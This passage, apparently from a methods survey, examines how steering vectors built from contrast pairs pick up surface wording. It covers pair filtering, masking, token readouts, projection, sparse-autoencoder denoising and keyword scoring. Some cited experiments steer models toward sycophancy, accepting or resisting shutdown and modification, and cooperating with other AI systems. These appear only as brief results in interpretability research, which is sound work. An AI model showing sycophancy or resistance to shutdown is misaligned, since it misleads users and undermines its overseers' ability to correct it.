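*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) includes a pair of texts that differ only in their final letter. Both offer a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week, and one ends with B, the impatient answer, while the other ends with A, the patient one. The recorded state comes from that letter's position, so the vector can reflect impatience only to the extent that the model has connected the letter with the option it stands for.

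Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven ways of turning the same questions into pairs. In some, the two prompts end in different answer letters, as above. Others omit the answer and begin with instructions or worked examples that encourage the trait in one prompt and discourage it in the other, and some do both. On 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat, all seven raised the average logit gap by similar amounts, but the gap moved in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

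The vectors were much less alike than their scores. Vectors from the same questions but different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, while vectors from repeated draws of 200 to 500 questions within one prompt type had cosines above 0.99. Each way of writing the pairs therefore produced its own reproducible direction, and more data would not have made these directions converge. High agreement between two halves of a dataset shows that the dataset is large enough, but not that the vector represents the concept.

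Scherbakov and colleagues also varied the prompt format and found much closer agreement, with average cosines of about 0.90 to 0.98 between formats. This is probably because their formats wrap both texts of a pair in the same words, which cancel in the subtraction. Braun and colleagues' instructions differ within a pair, so they do not cancel.

Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better on datasets where the individual differences pointed in nearly the same direction as their average. This agreement helps predict reliability, but it doesn't show that the pairs are clean, because balancing a set of pairs can lower the agreement while improving the vector. In the contamination formula, every pair gives 2c + 2t at p = 1, so agreement is perfect and contamination is at its worst. At p = 0.5, the pairs give 2c + 2t and 2c − 2t, which average to the clean vector 2c. If c and t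 are equally long and at right angles, each difference has a cosine of only 0.71 with that average.

In the longer thesis version, Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single straight direction approximates the behaviour poorly. This could happen, for example, when wording and meaning interact.

### Filtering generated pairs

Language models now write most large sets of pairs, so the pairs need automatic checks in place of a careful author. AutoLexSteer builds steering vectors from the clue lists of a guessing game. For each combination of a target word and a related word, GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of lists. The two lists in a pair share two or three clues that fit both words, and each has four or five clues of its own. AutoLexSteer then applies four filters to the pairs.

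A fixed set of rules first rejects any pair in which a clue is one of the two words or a variant of either, such as *teaching* for *teacher*. The rules also reject near-synonyms, empty words such as *thing* and *place*, and pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens. About 18% of the pairs fail. GPT-4o then answers six yes-or-no questions about each remaining pair, such as whether the lists stay in the same domain and match in style. It answers each question three times, and a pair is kept only if all the answers are favourable.

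For the third filter, Wang and colleagues train a simple classifier on the model's internal states to tell positive lists from negative ones, and they require an AUC of at least 0.70 on lists it has not seen. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive text above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last filter merges pairs whose positive lists share more than 85% of their tokens. About 130 of the 500 pairs remain.

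To see what each filter contributes, they removed one at a time and compared the judge's average scores, from 0 to 2, on openings that already suggested the target word:

| Filters in use | Judge's score |
| --- | --- |
| All four | 1.28 |
| Without the fixed rules | 1.18 |
| Without the GPT-4o check | 1.11 |
| Without the separability threshold | 0.84 |
| Without de-duplication | 1.26 |

The separability threshold contributes most to the score, but it doesn't filter out surface differences. A classifier could separate the lists just as well if all the positive entries were nouns and all the negative entries were phrases. The fixed rules and the GPT-4o check screen for such differences but contribute less to the score. A researcher who kept only the filters that raise the score most would therefore drop the ones that help prevent misreading it.

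The synonym rule is also weaker than it sounds. It uses WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy, and rejects clues whose similarity to either word exceeds 0.7. Wang and colleagues define similarity as 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of steps between two meanings. This equals 1 when two words share a meaning and 0.5 when they are one step apart, so the rule rejects only clues that share a meaning with one of the words. However, the paper also gives an example with a similarity of 0.86, which this formula cannot produce. The filtered lists still include *conviction* and *faith* as clues for *belief*, and *culpable* as a clue for *guilt*.

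Such clues may do no harm when steering between nouns, because the experimenter wants the model to produce a word. That reason doesn't apply to an honesty vector built the same way. The filters keep the word *honest* out of the lists, but the remaining clues are still words about honesty and appear only on the positive side, so a − b stays well above zero for those words.

### Stories that never name the emotion

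Fiction often conveys an emotion without naming it, and contrast pairs can do the same. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides 192 short stories for eight emotions, each with a matched neutral version. In one story about rage, a father finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on six withdrawals. In the neutral version, the fund has grown and the brother has co-signed the account, which shows six automatic deposits. Both versions include the father, the brother, the papers and the phone, and they are 82 and 81 words long.

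Three checks kept emotion words out of the stories. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote them under a rule that excluded the emotion's name, its synonyms, their variants and phrases such as *lost his temper*. An audit then compared the stories against lists of emotion words. Finally, VADER, a program that scores sentiment by looking up individual words, flagged emotionally loaded adjectives that the lists had missed. Keeman rewrote the flagged stories until only the situation conveyed the emotion.

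Keeman then tested the stories with three automatic methods. The most informative was a neural classifier trained to recognise emotions. It identified the intended emotion in 5.2% of the stories, compared with 82.5% of a set of texts that contain emotion words. It still gave the stories a higher average probability of being emotional (0.44) than the neutral versions (0.24).

The 5.2% is good evidence that the wording does not reveal the intended emotion to this classifier, but weaker evidence about the stories' meaning. Guessing among the classifier's seven categories would give 14.3%, and the classifier put most of its probability on disgust, whatever the intended emotion. The figure could be low because the classifier relies on keywords, but also because some stories suggest a different emotion from the intended one. Ratings by human readers would help to settle this, but the validation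 included none.

Removing emotion words does not make the remaining vocabulary equal. VADER rated about 3.1% of the text in the emotional stories as negative, against 1.1% in the neutral versions. The negative words were all ones that describe the events, such as *withdrawal*, *violations* and *died*, rather than emotion words. A vector from these pairs cannot get its direction from the word *furious*, but it may still contain a component for bad news. For a rage vector, an experimenter could subtract the grief stories instead of the neutral ones. Much of the bad news would cancel because the stories for both emotions use the same six settings, such as financial betrayal and medical failure.

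Keeman also supplies 48 vivid stories with no emotional content, about subjects such as a lathe cutting brass, to test whether a direction responds to emotion or to rich description. The paper releases these materials but does not use them to steer a model. In earlier work with 96 of the emotional stories, probes separated them perfectly from their neutral versions in six models, so the models' internal states differ between the two versions even without emotion words.

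### Two stories from one setup

One psychologist can write a few hundred texts, but a study of a thousand concepts needs about two million. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore had a language model write a setup, with a protagonist and fixed circumstances, and then continue it into two stories, one for each side of the concept. They used ten setups for each combination of ten genres, five languages and two generating models, which gives 1,000 stories per side. Because every setup appears on both sides, its contents largely cancel when the sides are compared.

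Variety also reduces the effect of individual words. If *careful* marks the cautious side only in the English stories, and those are a fifth of the set, then a − b for that word is at most 0.2. This reduction assumes that the model's internal states for *careful* and for its Spanish or Russian translation have little in common. If they share a direction, the effects of translated words can add up across languages just as those of English words do.

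Where the experimenter records the state also matters. In Braun's example, the whole vector comes from one answer letter. Scherbakov and colleagues average over every token of a story after the first 50. In a 350-token story, a single *careful* then directly supplies one of the 300 averaged states, although it can also influence the states at later tokens.

They name an explicit opposite for each concept, for a reason that applies to any set of pairs. A vector for calm that comes from subtracting the average of many other emotions, most of them unpleasant, points largely from unpleasant to pleasant. Contrasting calm with anxiety ties the vector to the intended distinction. (Calm is still more pleasant than anxiety, so some of this difference in meaning remains.)

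In the median pair of concepts, no story contains the name of its own side. The two sides still differ in vocabulary, and this affects how quickly the vectors stabilise. Scherbakov and colleagues compared the word frequencies of the two sides of each concept and found that vectors from separate samples agreed better when the vocabularies were less similar, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.65 in three models. Truthfulness versus lying and loyalty versus betrayal were among the slowest 5% of concepts to stabilise in every model.

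This finding has two possible explanations. Concepts that differ more in meaning may naturally call for different words, which would make the difference in vocabulary only a side effect. Or the words themselves may supply much of the direction, so that pairs with similar wording leave a weaker signal that takes more stories to find. Masking the words that reveal the concept before extracting the vector is one way to tell these explanations apart. Under either one, quick convergence is not a reason to trust a vector more.

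The choice of generator also affects the vector. Vectors from one generator's stories had a median cosine of about 0.87 with vectors from the other's. When a language was left out instead of a generator, the median was about 0.95. Each language model seems to have its own habits when writing, for instance, a deceptive character, so using a single generator risks building those habits into the vector.

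### When the words belong to the concept

Removing a word can remove part of the meaning. For example, a crossed design for politeness needs rude texts that contain *please*, but "Would you please stop wasting my time" is rude partly because of its *please*. The word contributes something different in a courteous request, so the interaction term is large and the clean average may represent neither use.

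Wang and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when they moved from nouns to behaviours. Their synonym rule discarded clues they considered legitimate, such as *truthful* for *honest*, so they turned the rule off. That is reasonable if the aim is a vector that evokes honesty in every way the word does, but it makes the vector poor evidence that the model represents honesty separately from the words associated with it.

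For emotions, the loss seems small by one measure. In Keeman's earlier experiments, probes' accuracy at identifying one of eight emotions fell by 1 to 7% when the texts contained no emotion words, and the drop was smaller in larger models. But a story without emotion words can change the subject and still be easy to classify. The father's story describes a cause of rage, and he does little except pick up a phone and put it down. Steering with a vector built from such stories might produce more stories about betrayal instead of angrier prose.

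If a vector from stripped pairs scores lower than the original, a measure that ignores vocabulary can help the experimenter find out whether stripping removed only contamination or also some of the intended content. Suppose both caution vectors, scaled to the same length, lower the recommended restaurant investment from $14,000 to $6,000, but the original gets a higher caution rating. Then the extra words raised the rating without changing the advice. If the stripped vector instead lowers the investment only to $11,000, the removed words probably carried something the model uses when it gives advice.

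Partial balance is sometimes enough. Lowering p from 1 to 0.75 halves the coefficient of t, and for many concepts a quarter of the pairs can reverse the usual wording without sounding absurd. If even that isn't possible, as may be the case with politeness, it is better to keep the words and claim control only over polite phrasing.

### A checklist for writing pairs

1. Name both sides of the contrast before writing, and decide which words count as part of the concept. Choosing these words after seeing the results makes it easy to excuse whatever the vector happens to promote.
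2. Write both texts from one setup, and change only what the concept requires. Check that the two sides also match in other respects, such as how pleasant or dramatic the events are.
3. Give each answer letter, each *Yes* or *No* and each position in the list of options to exactly half of the pairs.
4. Search for the concept's name, its variants, synonyms and set phrases. Remove them or use them equally on both sides.
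5. Compute a − b for every word and read the 50 largest values in each direction. This finds words that nobody thought to put on a list.
6. Compare length, punctuation, numbers and the final token, which matters most if the recorded state comes from the end of the text.
7. Train a classifier on word counts alone and test it on setups it has not seen. If it identifies the side almost every time, the vocabulary still gives the concept away.
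8. Show some pairs to readers who don't know the intended concept, and ask them what differs. If they can't tell, the edits may have removed the meaning as well as the words.
9. Extract separate vectors for each wording, letter, genre and generator, and report the cosines between them.
10. Publish the rejected pairs and the reasons for rejecting them, so that a reviewer can see whether the filters removed surface differences or merely pairs that steered badly.

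## Checking an extracted direction for word content

Even a vector extracted from carefully written contrast pairs partly encodes their wording. An experimenter can check for this before generating any text, because the checks require only the pairs, the model and the vector.

### Reading the promoted tokens

The quickest check is to compute w_z · v for every token z in the vocabulary and sort the tokens by the result. Through the direct path, the vector promotes the tokens at the top of the list and suppresses those at the bottom. The lists that Scherbakov and colleagues obtained for instant gratification include *fast*, *hurry* and *immediately* in Qwen3-8B, and *fast* and *immediate* in Llama-3.1-8B, along with word fragments such as *apid*.

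Lexical injection would also produce such a list, so the list doesn't confirm that the vector represents the concept. Suppose the internal state has three numbers. Every unembedding row has a zero in the third position, and later layers use the third number to work out a recommendation. If the row for *careful* is (0.4, 0.2, 0), the vectors (3, −1, 0) and (3, −1, 4) both have a dot product of 1 with it. Their dot products with every other token's row also match, so their lists are identical, but only the second vector changes the number used for the recommendation.

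A vector that comes from training on behaviour can also promote many words for the concept. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examines vectors recovered from fine-tuned models. For a model fine-tuned to behave safely, many of the ten most promoted tokens were words for caution in English and other languages. For the paper's other tasks, the vectors' most promoted tokens did not form a readable list.

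An unreadable list does not rule out lexical injection either. The unembedding matrix is suited to the residual stream after the last layer, and a vector from an earlier layer may not be in that form yet. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports coherent tokens for its vectors only from about layer 30 onward. The list also leaves out what later layers do with the vector. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) reports that the direct path accounts for only a small part of the measured effect of what a component writes into the residual stream.

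Every vector has 20 closest tokens, so the list should be compared with what a random vector would produce. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) describes a vector trained to help Llama-3-8B detect machine-written text. The tokens closest to it were a mixture of word fragments from several languages, and the largest cosine was 0.074. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers per position and about 128,000 tokens, so if its unembedding rows pointed in random directions, the largest cosine would be about 0.07 for any vector. The trained vector therefore has no detectable word content by this test, although it changes the representation that the detector uses.

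The lists of promoted words also vary more between models than the vectors' relations to each other do. Scherbakov and colleagues compared the top 20 words for the same concept in different models and found an average overlap of 0.028, or about one shared word. Yet the pattern of similarities between one concept's vector and all the others had a median rank correlation of 0.987 across models. Some promoted words could not have come from the stories, such as the Korean word for *together*, which the cooperation vector in Qwen3-8B promotes although none of the stories are in Korean. This counts against the vector merely copying tokens from its contrast pairs, but it is compatible with lexical injection, since a vector could promote words for togetherness in every language without making the model cooperate.

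The list of words a vector promotes is most useful for choosing which words to watch. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares vectors for values a model expresses when prompted with vectors for values it expresses unprompted. The prompted vectors repeatedly promoted the value's own keywords, such as *success* for achievement and *safety* for security, while the unprompted vectors promoted general terms such as *development* and *project*. The prompted vectors therefore need a word-only baseline more urgently, and it can be built from the words on their lists.

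### Masking words and extracting again

Masking tests whether the direction depends on particular words in the contrast pairs. The experimenter replaces the words that best distinguish the two sides, extracts a new direction and compares it with the original.

Scherbakov and colleagues did this for ten concepts in Qwen3-8B, using 200 English stories per side. For each concept, they counted how many stories on each side contained each word, then took the 30 words with the largest surplus on each side. They replaced each occurrence of these 60 marker words, on both sides, with a random filler such as *thing*, *place* or *part*. As a control, they replaced 60 other words sampled from the same stories.

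The table shows six of the ten concepts, measured at layer 21. The third column, calculated from the second, is the length of the part of the original vector perpendicular to the masked one, as a fraction of the original's length.

| Concept | Cosine, marker words masked | Perpendicular part | Cosine, other words masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in government | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Empathy for the vulnerable | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
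| Self-preservation | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Legalism | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Universalism | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Utilitarian push | 0.78 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The other four concepts had cosines between 0.95 and 0.97. Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that for most of these concepts the vector captures more than its characteristic vocabulary. The result shows that 60 words do not account for most of the direction, except perhaps for utilitarian push, but it is weaker evidence of how much of the vector's effect on words was removed.

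Two vectors with a cosine close to 1 can still differ considerably, because the perpendicular part is √(1 − cos²). At a cosine of 0.96, this is √(1 − 0.9216) = 0.28. In the earlier example of a random control, a cosine of 0.25 between the steering vector and the row for *careful* was enough to raise that word's logit by 2. A perpendicular part of 0.28 with a cosine of 0.9 to that row contributes 0.28 × 0.9 ≈ 0.25, which is enough to produce the same increase. So a vector could keep a cosine of 0.96 with its original after masking and lose all of its direct effect on the word, or keep the whole effect if the remaining part is the one that points toward *careful*. Computing w_z · v for the marker words before and after masking shows how much of the effect remains.

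A masked vector may still promote the masked words for two reasons. First, related words remain. In the stories about admitting or hiding an error, *sorry* appears in 39 of 200 stories on one side and in none on the other. Masking *sorry* and *apologize* would leave *fault* and *regret*, which the model has learned to associate with them. Second, internal states contain the model's predictions as well as what it has read. After "I'm so", the model may predict *sorry*, and its state reflects that prediction even if the next word in the edited story is *thing*.

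The control is also imperfect because it matches only the number of distinct words replaced. Marker words may appear more often than the sampled ones, so masking them may damage more of the text, and this damage could cause some of the drop in the cosine. A closer control would match the number of replacements in each story.

The test compares directions and involves no steering. It could be extended by splitting the original vector into components parallel and perpendicular to the masked vector, then steering with each separately, without rescaling. If the perpendicular component produces most of the extra concept words and the parallel component produces most of the change in decisions, masking has separated the two effects.

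### Telling the two sides apart by words alone

Masking 60 words is a weak test if hundreds of other words also differ between the sets of texts being compared. A classifier given only the words in each text, without their order, measures how well the whole vocabulary distinguishes those sets.

Scherbakov and colleagues represented each English story by its single words and two-word phrases, giving more weight to those that appear in few stories. They averaged these representations on each side and subtracted one average from the other, as they had done with internal states. They then used the resulting direction in word space to classify stories they had not used to compute it.

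The median AUC across the 1,036 pairs was 0.986, and 92% of the pairs exceeded 0.90. Removing the 107 most common function words, such as *the* and *to*, lowered the median only to 0.984. With shuffled labels, the AUC was about 0.5, the level expected by chance, in the pairs tested. Although both stories in a pair share characters and circumstances, vocabulary alone usually identifies which side a story belongs to. The exceptions tend to be contrasts in values that use similar words on both sides. Egoism versus altruism had an AUC of 0.719, and truthfulness versus lying had 0.834.

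A high AUC shows only that the vector could have absorbed vocabulary. In the masking test, self-preservation had the lowest separability of the ten concepts (0.62 without function words), and unit analysis had one of the highest (1.00), yet both directions kept a cosine of 0.96 after masking. Utilitarian push, with a separability of 0.94, changed the most. In this small sample, separability did not predict which directions depend on a few marker words.

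A low AUC is more informative, because it means the two sides differ little in individual words, so the vector can encode little of that difference. The experimenter can therefore repeat the word classifier after masking. If it still separates the sides almost perfectly, the masked texts still contain many lexical cues, and a high cosine between the old and new vectors is weak evidence that the direction represents meaning. Masking in larger steps, such as 60, 200 and 600 words, would show whether the direction starts to change as the classifier's accuracy falls.

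### What good classification leaves open

The extracted vector v can also serve as a classifier. The experimenter takes the dot product of v with each text's average internal state and checks whether texts on the positive side score higher. Leaving out a whole group of texts during extraction makes this test harder. Scherbakov and colleagues left out each language, each genre and each generating model in turn, then classified the omitted stories.

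| Omitted group | Median AUC | Median cosine with the group's own vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 0.997 to 0.999 | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Genre | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Generating model | 0.993 to 0.998 | 0.87 |

The ranges cover three models. A direction that succeeds on an unseen language does not depend on particular English tokens, but it could still depend on words for the concept, since translated words may share a direction.

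The vectors also found examples in real conversations and web pages, and the detections often fell near words associated with the concept, such as apologies when the concept was admitting an error. A judge then accepted a marked passage if its "wording or meaning" matched the concept. This standard is reasonable for a search tool, but a detector that responds only to vocabulary could meet it.

Perfect classification doesn't show what a direction will do in steering, because it only requires the positive texts to score higher than the negative ones. Suppose the first number in a state represents caution and the second represents the word *careful*, and that the two always occur together. Cautious texts then have the state (1, 1) and bold texts have (−1, −1). The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all separate them perfectly. But adding (1, 0) during generation changes only the caution component,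 while adding (0, 1) changes only the word component. The experimenter can't tell from these texts which vector they have, because the two components never vary separately.

Real vectors can also classify well while pointing in quite different directions. With only eight stories per side, Scherbakov and colleagues obtained a median AUC of 0.81 to 0.93 on unseen stories, but two vectors from separate sets of eight stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. They needed 128 stories per side to bring the cosine above 0.9.

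A readable direction may also have almost no effect when added. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) extracted a vector for explaining by analogy from seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The direction was present in every base model, but steering the Gemma-2 base models barely changed their scores. Their output probabilities also changed far less than those of the tuned versions, so base models' poor answers do not fully explain the weak result. Xu attributes the difference to how much instruction data a model saw in training, since the Qwen-2.5 base models, which had seen such data, responded better to steering.

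### Projecting words out of the vector

If the checks find word content, the experimenter can try to remove it. The formula given earlier removes the part of v along one word's unembedding row. Applying it to several words in turn doesn't work reliably when their rows aren't orthogonal, because a later removal can add back some of v's component along an earlier word's row.

For example, let v = (3, 1, 2), with rows (1, 0, 0) for *careful* and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for *cautious*. Removing the first gives (0, 1, 2), and then removing the second gives (−0.48, 0.36, 2). The vector now has a dot product of −0.48 with the row for *careful*, so it suppresses that word. Removing both together gives (0, 0, 2), which is neutral toward both. If the rows form the matrix W, the joint formula is

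v′ = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wv

Xu used the single-word version on the analogy vector. At strengths above 2, the steered models' output had collapsed, and Xu traced this to a component for the word *Imagine*. The contrasting prompts asked for either an analogy or a technical explanation, and Xu recorded the state at the last token of the prompt. At that position the model predicts the first word of its answer, which probably explains how *Imagine* entered the vector.

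Removing that word's unembedding direction shortened the vector by 1 to 5%. Xu takes this to confirm that the vector is mainly semantic, but the small percentages understate the word's share. If a vector becomes 5% shorter, the removed part was √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31 times as long as the original, and if it becomes 1% shorter, 0.14 times as long. Both are many times larger than the typical cosine between random directions in a model of this size. The projection also removes only one word's direction and leaves those of any other words that often introduce analogies.

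In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the repaired vector still raised the judged quality of analogies from 2.74 to 3.53 on a scale from 1 to 5, so that effect did not require the direct push toward *Imagine*. Xu reports that the repair resolved the collapse caused by the word, but the Gemma-2 models' scores still fell sharply with the repaired vector at strengths of 1.5 and above. The word component therefore cannot have been the only problem at high strength.

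Later layers can rebuild what projection removes. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) gives an example with behaviours instead of words. Steering toward one behaviour sometimes also produced another, so the experimenters removed the second behaviour's direction from the first one's vector at every layer. The edited vector still produced the intended behaviour and could still produce the unintended one.

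The opposite edit keeps the word directions and discards the rest. In *LocUS*, Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) restricted steering to the unembedding directions of words linked to the target property, such as *stupid* and *hate* for toxicity. They applied the restricted vectors to selected attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. They compared this method with ordinary difference-of-means steering on three models and three tasks: toxicity reduction, positive sentiment and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

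The restricted vectors did better in eight of the nine comparisons. In Mistral-7B, ordinary steering lowered the positive-sentiment score from 0.630 to 0.254, and the restricted version lowered it to 0.009. In deepseek-7b, the sycophancy score fell from 57.0 to 41.5 with ordinary steering and to 14.9 with the restricted version. The exception was sycophancy in Llama-8B, which rose slightly under both. Perplexity was usually higher, which is worse, with the restricted vectors. In the deepseek sycophancy test, it was 20.4 with the restricted version and 11.4 with ordinary steering.

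A vector made entirely from word directions can lower a sycophancy score by three quarters, so the same drop from an ordinary vector is weak evidence that the vector contains more than word directions or that its word content is unimportant. These results do not show, however, that the improvement consisted only of inserted or suppressed words. The edits take place inside the network, where later layers can use a word's direction for other purposes, and the method also changes where steering is applied.

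### Filtering with sparse autoencoders

Another repair uses a sparse autoencoder to keep some features of an internal state and drop others. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, filtered the states this way before extracting a vector. They computed each feature's average activation on each side of the contrast pairs and kept the k features whose averages differed most. They set the others to zero, rebuilt the states, added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, and took the difference of means as usual.

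The vectors were tested in Llama-3.1-8B on 50 open-ended questions per concept. The success rate is the increase in the share of answers that go in the desired direction. The last column gives the range over four values of k, from 1,000 to 10,000 out of 131,072 features.

| Steering toward | Unfiltered | Filtered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperating with other AI systems | 38% | 36 to 46% |
| Refusal | 34% | 26 to 32% |
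| Sycophancy | 16% | 20 to 26% |
| Accepting shutdown | 14% | 18 to 22% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 2% | 4 to 10% |
| Accepting modification | 14% | 10 to 18% |

Filtering helped at every k for three concepts and hurt at every k for refusal. Each question counts for two percentage points, so the largest gain, for sycophancy, is five answers. Reporting only the best k for each concept would also favour the filter, because it would take the best of four results on the same questions. Zhao and colleagues also put the discarded features back at increasing strength, and success generally fell, which supports their claim that many of those features were noise.

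The filter can keep words that differ consistently between the two sides. In the earlier notation c + s + eᵢ for the difference within a pair, it targets the noise eᵢ. It keeps features with a large average difference between the sides, and a surface difference s shared by all pairs produces one. If *careful* appears only in the cautious texts, its feature will probably rank near the top. The scoring could not reveal this problem, because for sycophancy the judge gave full credit to an answer that contained an explicit *yes*.

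To remove word content from the direction, the experimenter has to select features by what activates them rather than by how well they separate the two sides of the contrast. A feature that responds as strongly to *careful* in "a careful cook" as in a warning is a candidate for removal, while one that responds to warnings without the word should stay. The crossed texts described earlier can be used to make this comparison.

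Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that feeding the finished steering vector into the autoencoder and reading off its features is misleading. They decomposed a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B, and the most active feature had a value of 95.04. The same feature came first for a vector of zeros, with a value of 89.06, and four of the top five features were the same for both vectors.

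This is because an autoencoder learns from ordinary internal states, which are much longer than steering vectors and contain components present in nearly every text. The autoencoder's built-in constants offset these components. Subtracting one side of the pairs from the other removes the components from the steering vector, but the constants remain and activate features by themselves. Scaling the vector to a normal length does not help, because the components are still missing.

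A second problem is that a steering vector can work by reducing a feature that is active on the negative side, but these autoencoders only output values of zero or more. Among features active on either side of the corrigibility pairs, 51.2% were more active on the negative side. The decomposition can also turn such a reduction into a false positive. One feature fired strongly on the negative prompts, so the steering vector pointed away from it. A second feature rarely fired on either side, but the decomposition showed it as active because its cosine with the first was −0.82. An experimenter who read the second feature's label would name a concept that hardly occurred in the texts.

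Mayne and colleagues propose decomposing the states on each side before subtracting, which keeps the inputs normal and allows negative differences. The filter by Zhao and colleagues follows the same order. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains a sparse autoencoder on steering vectors. It matches each token's state in the positive texts with its nearest neighbour in the negative ones, trains on the differences, and interprets the resulting directions by steering with them. Training on differences addresses the mismatch in inputs, but interpreting directions by their steered output brings back the original scoring problem, because a direction that only inserts *careful* could easily be labelled "caution".

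## Scoring with keyword counts and topic classifiers

The easiest way to score a steering vector's effect is to count words in the output. Using a topic classifier, a program that assigns texts to subjects, takes little more effort. Anyone who applies the same word list or classifier to the same output gets the same result. But both methods depend largely on vocabulary, which is what lexical injection changes.

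### How the counts are made

With a list of words for the concept, an experimenter can compute the share of answers that contain at least one listed word, or the number of listed words per 1,000 words of output. A third measure doesn't require generated answers. The experimenter gives the model an unfinished sentence, adds up the probabilities that each listed word comes next, and takes the logarithm of the sum.

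Length and repetition affect the first two measures differently. In this invented example, a model writes 100 answers, and the listed words are scattered at random in all but one, which collapses into repetition.

| Output | Answers with a listed word | Listed words per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 words each, no steering | 33% | 2 |
| 400 words each, same vocabulary | 55% | 2 |
| 200 words each, one answer consists only of *careful* | 34% | 12 |
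| 200 words each, listed words six times as frequent | 91% | 12 |

Longer answers raise the share of answers that contain a listed word, even if the model uses those words no more often. A single answer that collapses into repetition raises the word rate as much as a sixfold increase across all the answers. Reporting both measures along with the average answer length reveals these cases. Counting each listed word only once per answer removes most of the effect of repetition.

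Keyword counts also depend on how the script matches words. A script that searches for strings of letters will find *wed* in *Wednesday*, *followed* and *allowed*. Even when it matches the right word, it doesn't account for the rest of the sentence, so it counts "there is no need to be careful" as caution.

The result depends most on where the word list comes from. The vector is most likely to promote words that mark one side of the contrast pairs, so a list taken from the extraction texts is a sensitive test for lexical injection but a poor test for the concept. A list taken from the vector's top tokens or from the steered answers is almost certain to show an increase. It is safer to have someone who has seen neither the pairs nor the outputs write the list before the experiment, and to report the extraction words separately. If only the extraction words become more frequent, the vector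 is probably promoting particular words. If words from both lists become more frequent, the vector may still be promoting synonyms.

### A false-positive rate that steering changes

To turn a count into a measure of behaviour, the experimenter needs a rule, such as treating every answer with a listed word as cautious. This rule is a detector, and it makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity s is the share of truly cautious answers that it flags, and its false-positive rate f is the share of all other answers that it flags. If a share π of the answers is truly cautious, the measured share is

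m = πs + (1 − π)f

Suppose that 10% of the unsteered answers are truly cautious, and that the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. It then flags 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 9.8% of the answers as cautious, which is close to the true share. Now suppose steering makes the model write *careful* in its answers without making them more cautious, and the false-positive rate rises to 40%. The detector then flags 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 44% of the answers, more than four times the earlier figure, although the true share is still 10%.

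A rise to 40% doesn't require extreme steering. In the earlier example of a 200-token answer, raising the logit of *careful* by 2 increased the word's chance of appearing at least once from 18% to 77%.

Validating the detector on unsteered text cannot reveal this problem. A larger validation set gives a more precise estimate of the 2%, but that rate no longer applies once steering has changed the text. Correcting the measurement with the old error rates doesn't help either. The usual correction solves the formula for π:

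π = (m − f) / (s − f)

With m = 0.44 and the unsteered rates, this gives 0.42 / 0.78 ≈ 54%, which is even further from the true 10%. With the correct false-positive rate of 40%, it gives 0.04 / 0.4 = 10%.

The error rates therefore have to be measured on steered text, and reading a modest number of answers is enough to show a problem of this size. In the example, 82% of the flagged answers are truly cautious without steering, and 18% are with it. Someone who reads 50 flagged answers from each condition should find about 41 cautious ones without steering and 9 with it. The reader shouldn't know which answers were steered, and should judge the advice itself.

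Reading 50 unflagged steered answers as well, and finding about two cautious ones, lets the experimenter estimate the true share:

0.44 × 9/50 + 0.56 × 2/50 ≈ 10%

The estimate is rough, because finding two in 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 14%. Experimenters who want to detect a small effect need to read many more unflagged answers.

A random vector would probably leave the false-positive rate near 2%, so comparing the steered score with that control would make the 44% look like a genuine effect. The word-only baseline is more useful here because the same words raise its false-positive rate too.

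### Counting wedding words

The wedding experiment by Turner and colleagues is an early example of keyword scoring. They built the vector by subtracting GPT-2-XL's state for a blank space from its state for the word *weddings*. For each injection layer, they generated 200 completions of 40 tokens from the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". Their keyword list was *wedding, weddings, wed, marry, married, marriage, bride, groom* and *honeymoon*, so the word used to build the vector also counted as a success.

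The increase from about 2% of completions to more than 90% at the best layer is too large to be explained by chance or by choosing the best layer. However, choosing a layer by keyword count favours the layer that inserts the most keywords, which may not be the one that best changes the meaning. Turner and colleagues also used a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's score each time the model uses it and so probably reduced the average number of wedding words per completion.

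The keyword rule would count one of their failed examples as a success. A stronger wedding vector, made from a pair of full sentences, produced broken text that included "This is my wedding". They list this output as notably ineffective.

They also steered toward other topics with single-word vectors and had GPT-3.5 score whether the completions were about the topic. Relevance rose by 5 to 20% for every topic except art. This is much less than the increase in wedding words, but the topics and steering strengths also differed, so the scoring method may not explain the gap.

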